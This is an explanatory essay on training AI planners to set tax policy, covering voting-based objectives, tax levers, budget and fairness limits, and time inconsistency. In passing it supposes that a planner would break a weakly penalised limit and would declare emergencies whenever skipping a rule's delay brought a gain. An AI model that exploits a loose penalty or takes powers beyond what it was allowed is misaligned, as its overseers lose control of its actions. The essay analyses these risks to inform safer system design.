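### Majorities and minorities

In the investment game, the rich player was outnumbered three to one, but she could protect herself by no longer contributing, which hurt the majority. Other minorities, such as people with a rare disability, lack that power because the majority's income hardly depends on theirs. They also have few votes, so a planner trained to win votes would gain little by spending money on them. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective. Somebody would then have to choose those protections, which brings back part of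 the problem that voting was supposed to solve.

In one version of the *LLM Economist* simulation, language-model workers hold an election every tax year. They can keep the current planner or choose a challenger, and the candidates publish platforms to win support. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office, though nobody had programmed them to form an alliance. Their utility was about 8,000 each, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower.

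With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the taxes. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule took effect and drifted when a poor one did. This run is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that elections stabilise long-run outcomes. Both results come from a single illustrated run, so they show what can happen under majority rule but not how often.

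Some voting rules treat minorities better than others. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses data from Aarau in Switzerland and Toulouse in France, where residents voted on how to spend part of the city budget. The researchers trained simulated voters to compromise, which they did mainly by backing cheaper projects, and the results were fairer than those of the real votes. The researchers also compared funding the most popular projects until the money runs out with a method called equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget to put towards projects they support. With equal shares, every simulated voter in both cities got at least something they had voted for, while under the first method this happened only in Toulouse. But satisfaction can rise because people settle for projects that are likely to win, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean residents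 got more of what they wanted.

### Combining preferences that conflict

Suppose five people rank three tax plans. Three of them prefer low taxes to medium and medium to high. The other two prefer medium to high and high to low. In head-to-head votes, the low-tax plan beats each of the others by three to two. The Borda count instead gives a plan two points for each first place and one for each second. Under this method, the medium plan wins with seven points, against six for the low-tax plan and two for the high-tax plan. Without the high-tax plan on the list, the low-tax plan would have won under both methods.

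The usual way of training language models on human feedback involves a similar hidden choice. Developers fit one reward to many people's comparisons. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) argues that the standard fitting method amounts to a Borda count, and constructs alternatives that match other voting rules. If a government used the standard method to learn a tax goal, its programmers would be choosing a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

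Majority voting can also produce cycles, in which every option loses to another. For example, three people might vote on how to divide 12 coins. A split of 6, 6 and 0 loses to one of 0, 8 and 4, because the second and third people gain. That split loses to 4, 0 and 8, which in turn loses to 6, 6 and 0. Koster and colleagues found no such cycles in their simulated tournament, but each scheme in it applied a single formula to all players. A planner with separate exemptions for parents, pensioners and farmers could assemble a new majority each time.

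*HCMD-zero* (2022) does not need researchers to choose a rival scheme. As Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, the method starts with a random scheme, collects votes from people who have played under it, uses imitations of those people to train a more popular scheme, and repeats the process. After about seven rounds, its scheme beat strong hand-written ones. If people's preferences are circular, the process might never settle, because each new scheme is trained to beat the last winner.

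Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know their behaviour will train a planner may try to influence the planner. Few would bother in a game played for a few pounds, but if a national tax were at stake, lobby groups would want their members among the participants.

### First impressions and considered views

Players in the Democratic AI elections voted after ten rounds under each scheme, in a session of 20 to 30 minutes. A follow-up experiment suggests that the most popular scheme can differ from the one that makes players the most money. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise the total money players took home, with no reward for votes. The players shared a pool that shrank when they kept coins and recovered when they paid them back. The researchers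 then studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simple rule to imitate it: share equally when the pool is nearly full, and otherwise favour those who paid back most.

In the final comparison, players earned more under a retrained planner than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They judged the rule fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. They had also received a full explanation of the rule but only a statement of the planner's aim, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the rule from a preference for knowing how it works. A planner trained on votes might have learned to favour the rule, even though it was less productive. A government might reasonably favour it too, since people have to live under a tax system as well as profit from it. The experiment also suggests a modest use for planners in finding ideas that people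 then turn into rules short enough to explain.

A vote records what people want at one moment. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling the DeepMind method "democratic" because democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and debate, where people may change their minds. Tacchetti and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original experiment, accept that votes provide "only a limited version of democracy" and hope language models could help people deliberate. A planner could learn from votes taken after a debate, but someone would still have to organise the debate and decide when to end it.

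### Whose votes, and on what?

The participants in the Democratic AI experiments were online workers in Britain and the United States. The researchers recorded no personal information, so nobody can reweight the votes to match either country's population. Rawat notes that a reward trained on an unrepresentative group doesn't represent society's preferences. A tax planner that relied on votes from a sample with few pensioners, for example, would probably undervalue pension exemptions.

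A government could recruit a better sample, but it would struggle to offer people the same kind of choice. The players experienced two complete schemes within half an hour and then compared them. Taxpayers can't try two tax codes for a decade each, so they would have to vote on descriptions or forecasts. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes choose differently when they learn from a description rather than from experience.

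The winning scheme also relies on information that no tax authority has. It pays people according to the share of their starting coins they contribute, and the planner is given both numbers. A tax authority can see what people earn but not what they could have earned. A surgeon who works one day a week and a cleaner who works six may report the same income, and an income tax treats them alike.

Koster and colleagues say their results do not support "AI government", and they would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt a scheme. Co-author Oliver Hauser calls the approach "only a prototype" in the University of Exeter's *'Democratic AI' makes more favoured economic policy decisions*.

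## The levers: rates, tax base, exemptions and credits

The planner in the investment game had one lever, the size of each player's share. A real tax code has thousands of settings, and some are much easier to hand to a learning system than others. A rate is easy because it is already a number, but "income" is harder because defining it takes many pages of law. From easiest to hardest, the levers are rates, bracket thresholds, credits, exemptions, the definition of the tax base, and new taxes.

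### Rates within fixed brackets

In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues fixed the cut-offs of seven income brackets. Each year the planner picked a marginal rate for each bracket, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points. That gives 21 options per bracket and 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible schedules. The planner's neural network assigned a separate probability to each rate in each bracket, which required only 147 outputs. Training shifted those probabilities towards rates that scored well.

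The Saez formula implies that high rates do the least damage in brackets that contain few people and have many people above them. A planner that follows this logic can produce odd schedules. In the four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, so a worker earning 100 coins faced a higher marginal rate than one earning 300. A finance minister would have to explain such schedules, but Zheng and colleagues write that they can't give an intuitive explanation of them.

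The planner also raised the rate on the first 9 coins. This did little harm in the simulation because all revenue is returned in equal shares, so workers who earned at least 9 coins got back roughly what they paid at this rate. In a country that spent the money on roads, the same rate would be a heavy burden on the lowest-paid.

### A whole schedule from two numbers

TaxAI has no brackets. Mi and colleagues describe the entire income tax with one formula:

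T(i) = i − (1 − τ) × i^(1 − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Here i is income and T(i) is the tax on it. The planner chooses τ (tau), which sets the general level of the tax, and ξ (xi), which sets how steeply marginal rates rise. The marginal rate at income i is 1 − (1 − τ)/i^ξ. If ξ is zero, the tax is flat at rate τ.

Mi and colleagues give the example of a household with an income of 91.6 and τ set at 0.2. With ξ at zero, the household pays 18.3 in tax. Raising ξ to 0.05 increases the tax to 30.1 and the marginal rate from 20 to 36 per cent. The same formula, with a separate level and slope, applies to wealth. At a level of 0.5 and a slope of 0.05, the household pays 653 of its 1,040 in savings in a single year.

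| | AI Economist | TaxAI |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Seven marginal rates | Level and slope of the income tax, level and slope of the wealth tax, public spending as a share of GDP |
| Settings | 21 for each rate | A continuous range for each lever |
| Fixed by the designers | Bracket cut-offs, what counts as income | Consumption tax of 6.5%, what counts as income and wealth |
| Possible shapes | Any, including rates that rise, fall and rise again | Smooth curves only |

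(*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* counts the consumption tax among TaxAI's levers, but Mi and colleagues' planner does not set it.)

A smooth curve is easier to defend than a zigzag, but whenever ξ is above zero, the tax depends on the unit of money. If the income of 91.6 is in thousands of dollars, the marginal rate is 36 per cent. If the same income is entered as 91,600 dollars, the rate is 55 per cent. Inflation has a similar effect, so marginal rates would rise a little every year unless someone adjusted the formula.

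### Bracket thresholds

A planner could also choose where each bracket begins. There are about 1.2 billion ways to pick six thresholds from 100 possible incomes. Combining these with the AI Economist's possible rates gives about two billion billion tax schedules. Thresholds are also harder to learn than rates. Moving a threshold between two brackets with the same rate changes nothing, so the planner gets no feedback on where to put it until the rates differ.

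The household from the opening example pays 10 per cent on its first $30,000 of taxable income and 30 per cent above that. If the threshold drops to $29,000, the household pays $200 more, as does everyone else above $30,000. People with taxable incomes between $29,000 and $30,000 have a smaller increase, but their marginal rate triples. A planner can also raise taxes by keeping thresholds fixed while wages rise, which few voters would notice.

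Movable thresholds also make it possible to single people out. The AI Economist applies the same tax schedule to everyone, but in its four-worker economy, the bracket from 204 to 510 coins applied directly to only one worker, the most skilled builder. A planner that could move thresholds might similarly draw a bracket around a handful of very rich taxpayers.

### Credits and phase-outs

Many credits and benefits shrink as income rises, including council tax support, which cuts the local property tax bills of poor households in Britain. English councils design their own schemes for people of working age. According to *How does council tax support shape household incomes and work incentives?* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research group, a council can change the definition of income and three numbers: the maximum award, the income at which withdrawal starts, and the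 taper (the share of each extra pound that is withdrawn).

Changes that save the same amount can hurt different people. The study compares raising the taper from 20 to 100 per cent with making every household pay at least 10 per cent of its bill. Both would save about as much as councils' actual cuts. The higher taper takes money from people with earnings, while the minimum payment also takes it from people with no other income. The two changes would score about the same for a planner rewarded only for savings, even though many households fell into arrears when councils introduced minimum payments.

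Credits also combine with taxes and with each other. For example, an employee might get a £100 raise while paying income tax and National Insurance (a payroll tax) and receiving both council tax support and universal credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

| Deduction | Amount lost | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax and National Insurance (28%) | £28.00 | £72.00 |
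| Universal credit (55% of what is left) | £39.60 | £32.40 |
| Council tax support (20% of what is left) | £6.48 | £25.92 |

Her marginal rate is 74 per cent, although none of the separate rates that make it up is above 55 per cent. Someone who earns too little to pay tax has a marginal rate of 64 per cent.

This is why the three levers can't be tuned separately. If she turns down the raise, the council is £6.48 worse off than if she had accepted it, and national government is £67.60 worse off. A planner that set only the council's taper, with the council's budget as its reward, would leave out more than nine-tenths of the combined loss. If three separate planners each added 10 points to their own rate, she would keep about £15 of the £100. A single planner in charge of all three rates could count the whole loss, but it would have far more power than one that adjusted a local taper. A legislature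 could also merge the benefits before bringing in a planner. In *Universal Credit* (2024), the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that folding council tax support into universal credit would cut the share of workers with marginal rates above 75 per cent from 6 per cent to practically zero.

The measure of income can matter as much as the taper. Some councils ignore the part of universal credit that covers rent. In one of the Institute for Fiscal Studies' examples, a homeowner and a renter each receive £300 of universal credit, of which £250 of the renter's is for housing. Each then earns £200 more and loses £110 of universal credit, so each is £90 better off before council tax support changes. But the council had been counting only £50 of the renter's universal credit, so it counts a loss of only £50 and treats the renter as £150 better off. As a result, the renter faces a marginal rate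 of 70 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the homeowner, a difference the institute doubts anyone intended.

Nearly half of English councils now set support by income band, so it stays level within a band and drops when income crosses into the next one. Councils adopted bands to avoid sending a new bill every time someone's pay changed. But a worker whose raise crosses into a higher band can lose more in support than the raise adds, a marginal rate above 100 per cent.

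Similar problems arise in the United States, where the Niskanen Center's *Family Benefits in America 2025 Report Card* describes benefits that phase out at the same time. The center says the earned income tax credit, for low-paid workers, alone takes back about 21 cents of each extra dollar earned by a worker with two children. The problem also affects people who are not poor. *The Budget 2025 tax calculator* (2025), from Tax Policy Associates, shows that teachers and doctors in Britain can face marginal rates above 60 per cent.

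### Exemptions

An exemption may be an amount, such as the $10,000 that the example household earns tax-free, or a category, such as food. A system can adjust an amount as easily as a threshold. Each category is either exempt or taxed, so 30 categories allow about a billion combinations.

Some tax reliefs depend on several numbers. In 2025 the United States let taxpayers deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes from their income. The cap falls by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, until it reaches $10,000. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) expresses this rule in a few lines of code, and a planner could adjust every number in it. But reducing the cap as income rises also increases the effective marginal tax rate. For someone with an income of $550,000 and more than $40,000 of state and local taxes, each extra dollar of income removes 30 cents of deduction,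 so taxable income rises by $1.30. If the official marginal rate is 35 per cent, the effective rate is 45.5 per cent.

Exemptions also make it easy to favour particular industries. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and many American states exempt data centres from sales tax. A planner rewarded for growth might grant such exemptions freely if its simulator included the new investment but not the schools that the lost revenue would have paid for.

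### Taxing people by their traits

Many credits depend on a trait of the taxpayer, such as being a parent or having a disability. Economists call such a trait a tag when the government uses it to identify people who are likely to need support. In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) showed that the logic of tagging leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that tall people should pay more tax than short people with the same income, because height is correlated with wages.

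A government that wants to maximise total well-being would like to move money from people with high earning power to people with low earning power. It can observe income but not earning power, and taxing income discourages work. Tall people earn more on average, and people can't change their height to lower their tax. A tax on height would therefore move money in roughly the right direction without discouraging work.

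Mankiw and Weinzierl calculated the best height tax from data on 1,738 white American men in their thirties:

| Height | Average hourly wage | Average payment under the best tax |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 inches | $14.84 | Receive 13% of their income |
| 70 to 72 inches | $16.74 | Pay 3.8% |
| Over 72 inches | $17.28 | Pay 7.1% |

A tall man earning $50,000 would pay about $4,500 more than a short man on the same income. Researchers disagree about why tall people earn more. One study points to confidence gained in adolescence, and another to better nutrition in early childhood, which helps both height and cognitive ability. The reason doesn't matter for the tax, because the calculation requires only a stable correlation between height and wages.

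In the same way, training a planner on data that include personal traits would raise taxes on people with any trait that goes with high earning power, whether or not anyone intended it. Removing a sensitive trait from the data may not help much, because other traits can stand in for it. Mankiw and Weinzierl note that if their sample had included women, height would have served partly as a proxy for sex. Location can be a proxy for ethnicity. Suppose two equally large ethnic groups have average earning power of $60,000 and $40,000, and 90 per cent of each lives in its own district. The districts then average $58,000 and $42,000. A planner trained with addresses but not ethnicity can still base taxes on four-fifths of the gap between the groups, and its estimates of earning power will be wrong for people who live in the other group's district.

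A planner that maximises well-being would put higher taxes on groups that earn more, while one that maximises revenue would put them on groups whose earnings respond least to tax. Mankiw and Weinzierl cite a survey in which the median labour economist put the elasticity of labour supply at 0.18 for men and 0.43 for women. If reported income responds in the same way, the revenue-maximising formula, 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity, gives a flat tax of 85 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women. The revenue-maximising planner would also put higher taxes on people who can't easily change how much they earn, such as a sole earner with a mortgage.

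The usual objection to tagging is that people in the same position should pay the same tax, a principle known as horizontal equity. Defenders reply that tax systems already take account of children and disabilities. They also ask why society should give up well-being to treat people equally within somewhat arbitrary groups. Mankiw and Weinzierl leave readers to choose between accepting the height tax and questioning the theory behind it.

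Mankiw and Weinzierl's figures suggest that rejecting the height tax would sacrifice little. The tax produces a gain worth 0.19 per cent of national income, and almost all of that comes from making tall people worse off to help short ones. A version that left nobody worse off would raise only about $4 a year from each man of medium height. Better predictors would produce larger gains, and Mankiw and Weinzierl suggest that genes could one day be the ideal tag.

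### The tax base

American law exempts from tax some of the profit people make when they sell their homes. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) use this rule in *Catala* to show how tax law is built. The seller must have owned the home and used it as a "principal residence" for at least two of the previous five years. The exemption is limited to $250,000, or $500,000 for some couples, and sellers can normally use it only once every two years. The law adds further exceptions later in its text, including one for widows and widowers.

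A planner could vary the dollar limits and the number of years, but it couldn't adjust the phrase "principal residence" in numerical steps. A legislature could replace the phrase with "any home" or "the home where the seller sleeps most often", but scoring each wording would require estimating how many sales it would cover and how courts would read it. Someone who spends weekdays in a city flat and weekends at a family house might qualify under one wording and not another.

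Current simulators can't help with this. In the AI Economist, income is any increase in a worker's coins over the year, while in TaxAI it is wages plus interest. Neither simulation has homes that people live in and sell at a profit, so a planner trained in either could learn nothing about how to tax those profits. Real taxpayers would also respond to a new definition of income by moving income outside it.

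### Tax law as computer code

A planner could in principle edit statutes if they were written as programs. Governments already use code to calculate tax bills. France's income tax runs on about 80,000 lines in a language that the tax authority created in 1990, and Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) found that the code had become increasingly hard to update when the law changed. Catala is a newer language that follows the structure of statutes, with a general rule first and exceptions that override it. Lawyers can check the code for each paragraph of law against the text. When Merigoux and colleagues wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala, they found a bug in the official software.

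AI has made this work much cheaper. Han and colleagues used language models to turn American tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code, with a separate function for each box on a form. Their system ran the code on sample returns, found the boxes with wrong answers and rewrote only those functions. The best version got all 51 new test returns right, while the best model without such code scored 66 per cent.

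Code like this makes the numerical levers easy for a planner to find and change. Officials could also run a proposed change on thousands of returns before a vote. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) suggests that policymakers could learn sooner how an amendment would affect revenue. A complete translation would also help tax advisers, who could search for loopholes by running a simulation, as *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) points out.

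A person still has to interpret the terms of a tax rule after it is written as code. Catala's version of the home-sale rule takes the periods when a home was the principal residence as an input. The program adds up the days correctly, but a person must first decide which home was the principal one. Tax law has fewer vague terms than most law, according to *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a project on Dutch insolvency rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) attributes to Australian commentators the view that a human has to make the decision where terms are vague. Han and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using forms and instructions, which officials had already written in concrete terms for ordinary taxpayers.

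Even careful coders can get the law wrong. For *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies legally counted as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax benefits. Its answers agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of 10,901 annual statements in which the companies reported their own status. Adding one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until 2018, raised this to about 90 per cent. Lawyers can read part of that provision in two ways, and where the readings gave different answers, the records matched Bae's reading in 130 of 189 cases. Bae also cites an experiment in which legally trained people coded the same Australian copyright law differently unless they agreed on key terms first. A planner that redefined the tax base every year would need a new transitional provision each time,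 and each one would bring new disputes about how to read it.

### New taxes

An entirely new tax is the hardest lever to hand over, because a planner can only adjust settings that its designers have listed. The designers could list possible taxes at a rate of zero and let the planner raise the rates. But Ramzanali's 34 options for taxing AI alone allow about 17 billion on-off combinations, not counting the choice of rates.

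But for each option, the designers need to define the tax base, decide who pays and simulate realistic responses to the tax. For a token tax, they would have to decide what counts as a token and whether AI companies or their business customers pay. The simulated economy would need companies that can switch to models that use fewer tokens or buy AI services abroad. Without those responses, raising the tax would bring in more revenue without shrinking its base, and a planner rewarded for raising revenue would set it as high as the designers allowed. TaxAI has only one firm, which makes a single product from labour and capital, so it couldn't test a token tax.

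A language model could propose taxes that nobody had listed, but programmers would have to model each new tax and people's responses to it in the simulator before anyone could score it. The programmers' assumptions would largely determine whether the tax looked worthwhile.

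## Limits on budget, fairness and the pace of change

A limit restrains a planner in a way that a goal can't. If low public debt is part of the goal, the planner will keep sacrificing incomes or services to reduce debt a little further. If the law instead caps debt at 60 per cent of GDP, the planner can't exceed that level and gains nothing by going below it.

### Forbidding a setting or charging for it

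Designers can make a limit hard or soft. A hard limit prevents the planner from choosing any setting that would break it. A soft limit allows those settings but subtracts a penalty from the planner's reward when it chooses one.

Hard limits on the tax settings themselves are easy. If the law caps a rate at 50 per cent and the planner proposes 55, a line of code cuts it to 50. Limits on results are harder, because the effect of a tax on output depends on how people respond. In the usual notation, as in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is:

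maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the total reward expected from the decision rule π, C(π) is the expected total of whatever the limit restricts, and d is the most the limit allows. Researchers often solve this by turning the limit into a price. They maximise the Lagrangian:

J(π) − λ × [C(π) − d]

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of each unit of C. At the right price, the planner's best choice just meets the limit.

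In the toy economy, a planner that maximised equality times output chose a flat tax of 60 per cent, which cut output by 20 per cent. If the legislature allows output to fall by at most 10 per cent, the highest permitted rate is about 34 per cent. This is because output at tax rate t is (1 − t)^0.25 of its untaxed level, so 1 − t must be at least 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Equality times output rises with the tax rate up to 60 per cent, so 34 per cent is also the best permitted rate. At that rate, the poorest person ends up with about $5,700 a year less than at 60 per cent.

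The Lagrangian for this problem is [1 − (1 − t)/2] × (1 − t)^0.25 − λ × [0.9 − (1 − t)^0.25], which peaks at t = 0.6 − 0.4λ. A λ of 0.64 lowers the rate to 34 per cent. It also means that loosening the limit to let output fall by one more percentage point would raise the score by about 0.006, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose the designers don't know this price and guess a penalty, which they charge only on output below the 90 per cent line.

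| Penalty per unit of shortfall | Tax rate chosen | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 15% |
| 0.64 or more | 34% | 10% |

With a penalty of 0.3, the planner breaks the limit because its score after the penalty is 0.613, compared with 0.605 if it had kept to it. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robot training, describes the same weakness in fixed penalties. A penalty can also be too strong. If the designers fix λ at 1 in the Lagrangian, which rewards extra output even above the required level, the planner picks a tax rate of 20 per cent, well below what the legislature would have accepted.

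Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties of this second kind for non-negotiable requirements. Finding the right weight can take many training runs (seven in one of their examples), and for some problems no weight works. Their other objection, that penalty weights are less transparent than explicit limits, matters more for a legislature. Anyone can check a limit such as "output may fall by at most 10 per cent", and relaxing it is a visible change. Cutting a penalty weight from 0.64 to 0.3 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like technical tuning.

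The IRS already has to balance two aims in its audits, raising money and accurately estimating how much tax goes unpaid. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) formulates this problem both as a weighted sum of the two aims and as a search for the most revenue at a required level of accuracy. The second version can use official accuracy standards directly as its constraint.

Training can adjust λ, so the designers don't have to guess it. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows when the planner exceeds the limit, and a second network learns to predict how much of the allowance each choice will use. In the toy economy, suppose λ starts at zero and rises each round by four times the shortfall in output. The tax rate then falls from 60 per cent to 43, 38, 36 and 35, and settles at 34.

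But every rate on the way to 34 breaks the limit. This does no harm in a simulator, but in a real economy with one round a year, output would be too low for several years. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of multiplier reacts only after a breach, and late if the measurements are late. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft limits in training and a hard filter once the system is in use.

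Even a hard filter on results depends on the accuracy of the model that predicts them. If the real elasticity in the toy economy is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the 34 per cent rate that the filter permitted cuts output by 19 per cent.

### Budgets and minimum incomes

A planner can balance a budget exactly if something else absorbs the errors in its forecasts. In *LLM Economist*, the rebate does this. The simulation collects the tax and then returns all of it in equal shares, so spending always equals revenue. A government that has promised pensions and salaries can't return everything it collects. In *TaxAI*, Mi and colleagues let debt absorb the errors. Next year's debt equals this year's debt plus interest and spending, minus taxes. That equation alone puts no limit on debt, so a government would want to add a ceiling.

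A minimum income after tax can conflict with other limits. In the toy economy, guaranteeing everyone $25,000 takes a tax rate of at least 49 per cent, but the limit on lost output allows at most 34 per cent, so no flat tax satisfies both. A planner with hard limits would have no permitted choice. If the planner used multipliers instead, the multipliers on both limits would rise indefinitely. The legislature would have to specify in advance which limit to relax, or add a lever, such as a credit for the poorest, that might satisfy both.

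A limit can apply on average or in every case. Standard methods limit the expected total, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so a planner could keep the average income shortfall low while leaving a few families with almost nothing. A guaranteed minimum therefore needs a separate limit for each household.

For deficits, a limit on the average may be better than a limit on each year. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example where the best permitted plan takes an unsafe action half the time and a safe one otherwise. Blocking the unsafe action entirely would rule out that plan. Banning a deficit in any single year would likewise prevent a government from borrowing in recessions and repaying in booms.

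### Equal treatment

Horizontal equity can also be a limit, requiring that the taxes of any two people whom the law regards as alike differ by no more than some small amount, perhaps zero. If the limit were soft, with a penalty for breaking it, the height tax would return whenever its gain in well-being exceeded the penalty. Ramirez and colleagues give a similar example, in which developers accept a small fairness gap in exchange for accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

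The simplest hard limit for fairness restricts the tax formula's inputs. If the formula uses only income and number of children, two people with the same income and number of children pay the same tax, whatever the planner has learned. *LLM Economist* and TaxAI go further and apply one schedule to everyone. But someone still has to decide which differences between people should affect their tax. If the planner can move thresholds, a rule that every bracket must contain at least 1 per cent of taxpayers would stop it from singling out a few rich people.

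### Caps on yearly change

*LLM Economist* lets its planner change each bracket's rate by at most 20 percentage points a year, to avoid unrealistically large moves and erratic results. This cap is very loose by the standards of real tax systems. The upper rate for the household in the opening example could rise from 30 to 50 per cent in one year, which would cost the household $4,000 if its income stayed the same, and could reach 90 per cent within three years.

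The simulation also suggests that a planner does better when it sets taxes less often. The planner reached 62 per cent of the best possible welfare with 8 steps in a tax year, 85 per cent with 64 and 90 per cent with 128. Longer years brought no further gain. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new schedule, so in short years the planner was judging taxes by how people behaved before they had adapted. The planner had a few dozen tax years in every run, so the number of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference.

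### Why the best choice each year can be a bad plan

Caps on change also help with time inconsistency, which would be a problem even if the goal and the simulator were perfect. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one today but no longer the best once people have acted on it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that makes the best choice afresh each year can therefore leave everyone worse off. Suppose it is best for nobody to build on a flood plain, but best to build dams if houses are already there. People who know this will build the houses, and the government will build the dams. A binding refusal to build dams would have kept people away.

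Fischer (1980) applied the idea to taxes on capital and labour in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*. The example below uses invented numbers and follows a simplified version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). People decide how much to save before they know next year's taxes. Capital income is 100 × (1 − the capital tax they expect), and labour income is 300 × (1 − the labour tax). The government must raise 64. Saving and working have a cost equal to half the after-tax income people expect to receive, and well-being is after-tax income minus that cost.

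| | Binding rule | Surprise | People expect the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Capital income | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Tax on labour | 20% | 0% | 31% |
| Labour income | 240 | 300 | 207 |
| Revenue | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Well-being | 128 | 134 | 72 |

Taxing capital and labour at 20 per cent each is the best plan the government can announce. But when the year arrives, people have already saved, and a higher tax on capital can't undo that. An 80 per cent tax on capital then raises all the revenue, the tax on labour drops to zero, people work more, and well-being rises to 134. A planner that re-optimises at this point will choose the surprise tax, even though its only goal is everyone's well-being. Once people expect this, they stop saving, and the tax on labour has to raise all the revenue. The surprise adds 6 to well-being once, but the loss of trust then reduces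 each year's well-being by 56.

Kydland and Prescott stress that a government doesn't have to be short-sighted to go wrong. It can weigh every future effect of today's tax, but nothing makes it count how expecting that tax affected people's earlier decisions about saving. The problem comes from taxes that change behaviour, and Tesfatsion (1986) notes in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government* that it disappears in Fischer's model when the government uses only taxes that don't.

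A frozen decision rule can be an advantage, because savers know that next year's tax will come from the same rule. Retraining the planner every year removes that assurance. Kydland and Prescott observed that solving a tax problem again, with past decisions taken as given, produces a different plan from the original even when nothing unexpected has happened. But freezing the rule isn't quite enough, because people had already saved some capital before the rule existed. A planner could gain by taxing that capital heavily once and lightly afterwards. To limit this, a cap on yearly tax changes would have to apply from the planner's first day.

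Kydland and Prescott also simulated something close to annual retraining. Officials chose the best investment tax credit, assuming firms would keep behaving as before. Firms adapted, economists re-estimated their behaviour, and officials chose again. In one case the economy improved for two rounds, then got worse, and ended up much worse off than if the credit had never changed. In another, the swings grew larger with every round. These were small models from the 1970s, but a government that kept updating its simulator with new data would follow the same cycle of estimating, optimising and re-estimating.

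A promise to tax capital moderately may be more credible than a promise not to tax it at all. *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (Lukyanov and Ly, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which one authority sets taxes and a separate executive may later seize what investors have left. A moderate capital tax leaves less to seize, so the executive is more likely to respect the law, and under some conditions investment rises. The result depends on keeping the tax revenue out of the executive's reach.

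### When a rule should bend

Reputation can sometimes replace a binding rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that a patient government may keep its promises to avoid losing people's trust. This works best when people can easily see what the government is doing, which favours a short rule, such as "no capital tax rate may rise by more than two percentage points a year", over a neural network. Stokey also shows that a simple rule can be worthwhile when a bad government might take office, because it restrains a bad government a lot and a good one only a little. For the same reason, a simple rule can be worthwhile when a planner may have undiscovered faults.

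The main argument against rules is that they still apply in emergencies. Suppose a government spends 30 and taxes incomes of 100 at 30 per cent, and a recession cuts incomes to 90. With an elasticity of 0.25, the government would need a rate of about 34 per cent to balance its budget, just when people can least afford it. If a cap limits the rise to two points, the government can charge only 32 per cent, which raises 28.6 and leaves it 1.4 short. If deficits were also banned outright, the planner would have no permitted tax rate unless the government cut spending.

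The Royal Swedish Academy accepts that a fixed rule can be worse than no rule if it makes the economy swing too much. In theory, it prefers a rule that specifies the response in advance, such as a tax cut when unemployment passes 8 per cent, so that people can plan around it. A planner's decision rule already has this form, though its response to an unfamiliar crisis may be poor. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) adds that committed plans work less well over long periods, as events diverge from what the planner expected.

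Kydland and Prescott suggested that new tax rules should take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. A government using a planner would have to keep the power to declare emergencies, because a planner with that power would use it whenever skipping the delay brought a gain.

### What unpredictable taxes cost

Fernández-Villaverde, Guerrón-Quintana and colleagues (2013), in *Fiscal Volatility Shocks and Economic Activity*, measured how far American taxes and spending strayed from their usual pattern between 1970 and 2010. For the average tax rate on capital income, the typical quarterly surprise was 0.7 percentage points. They then used a model of the American economy to estimate what happens when future taxes and spending become much harder to predict but current ones stay the same. In the model, output fell by 0.14 per cent, about as much as after a 0.3-point rise in interest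 rates. When interest rates were already at zero and couldn't fall to offset the shock, output dropped by 1.7 per cent and investment by 7.9 per cent. Most of the effect came from uncertainty about taxes on capital.

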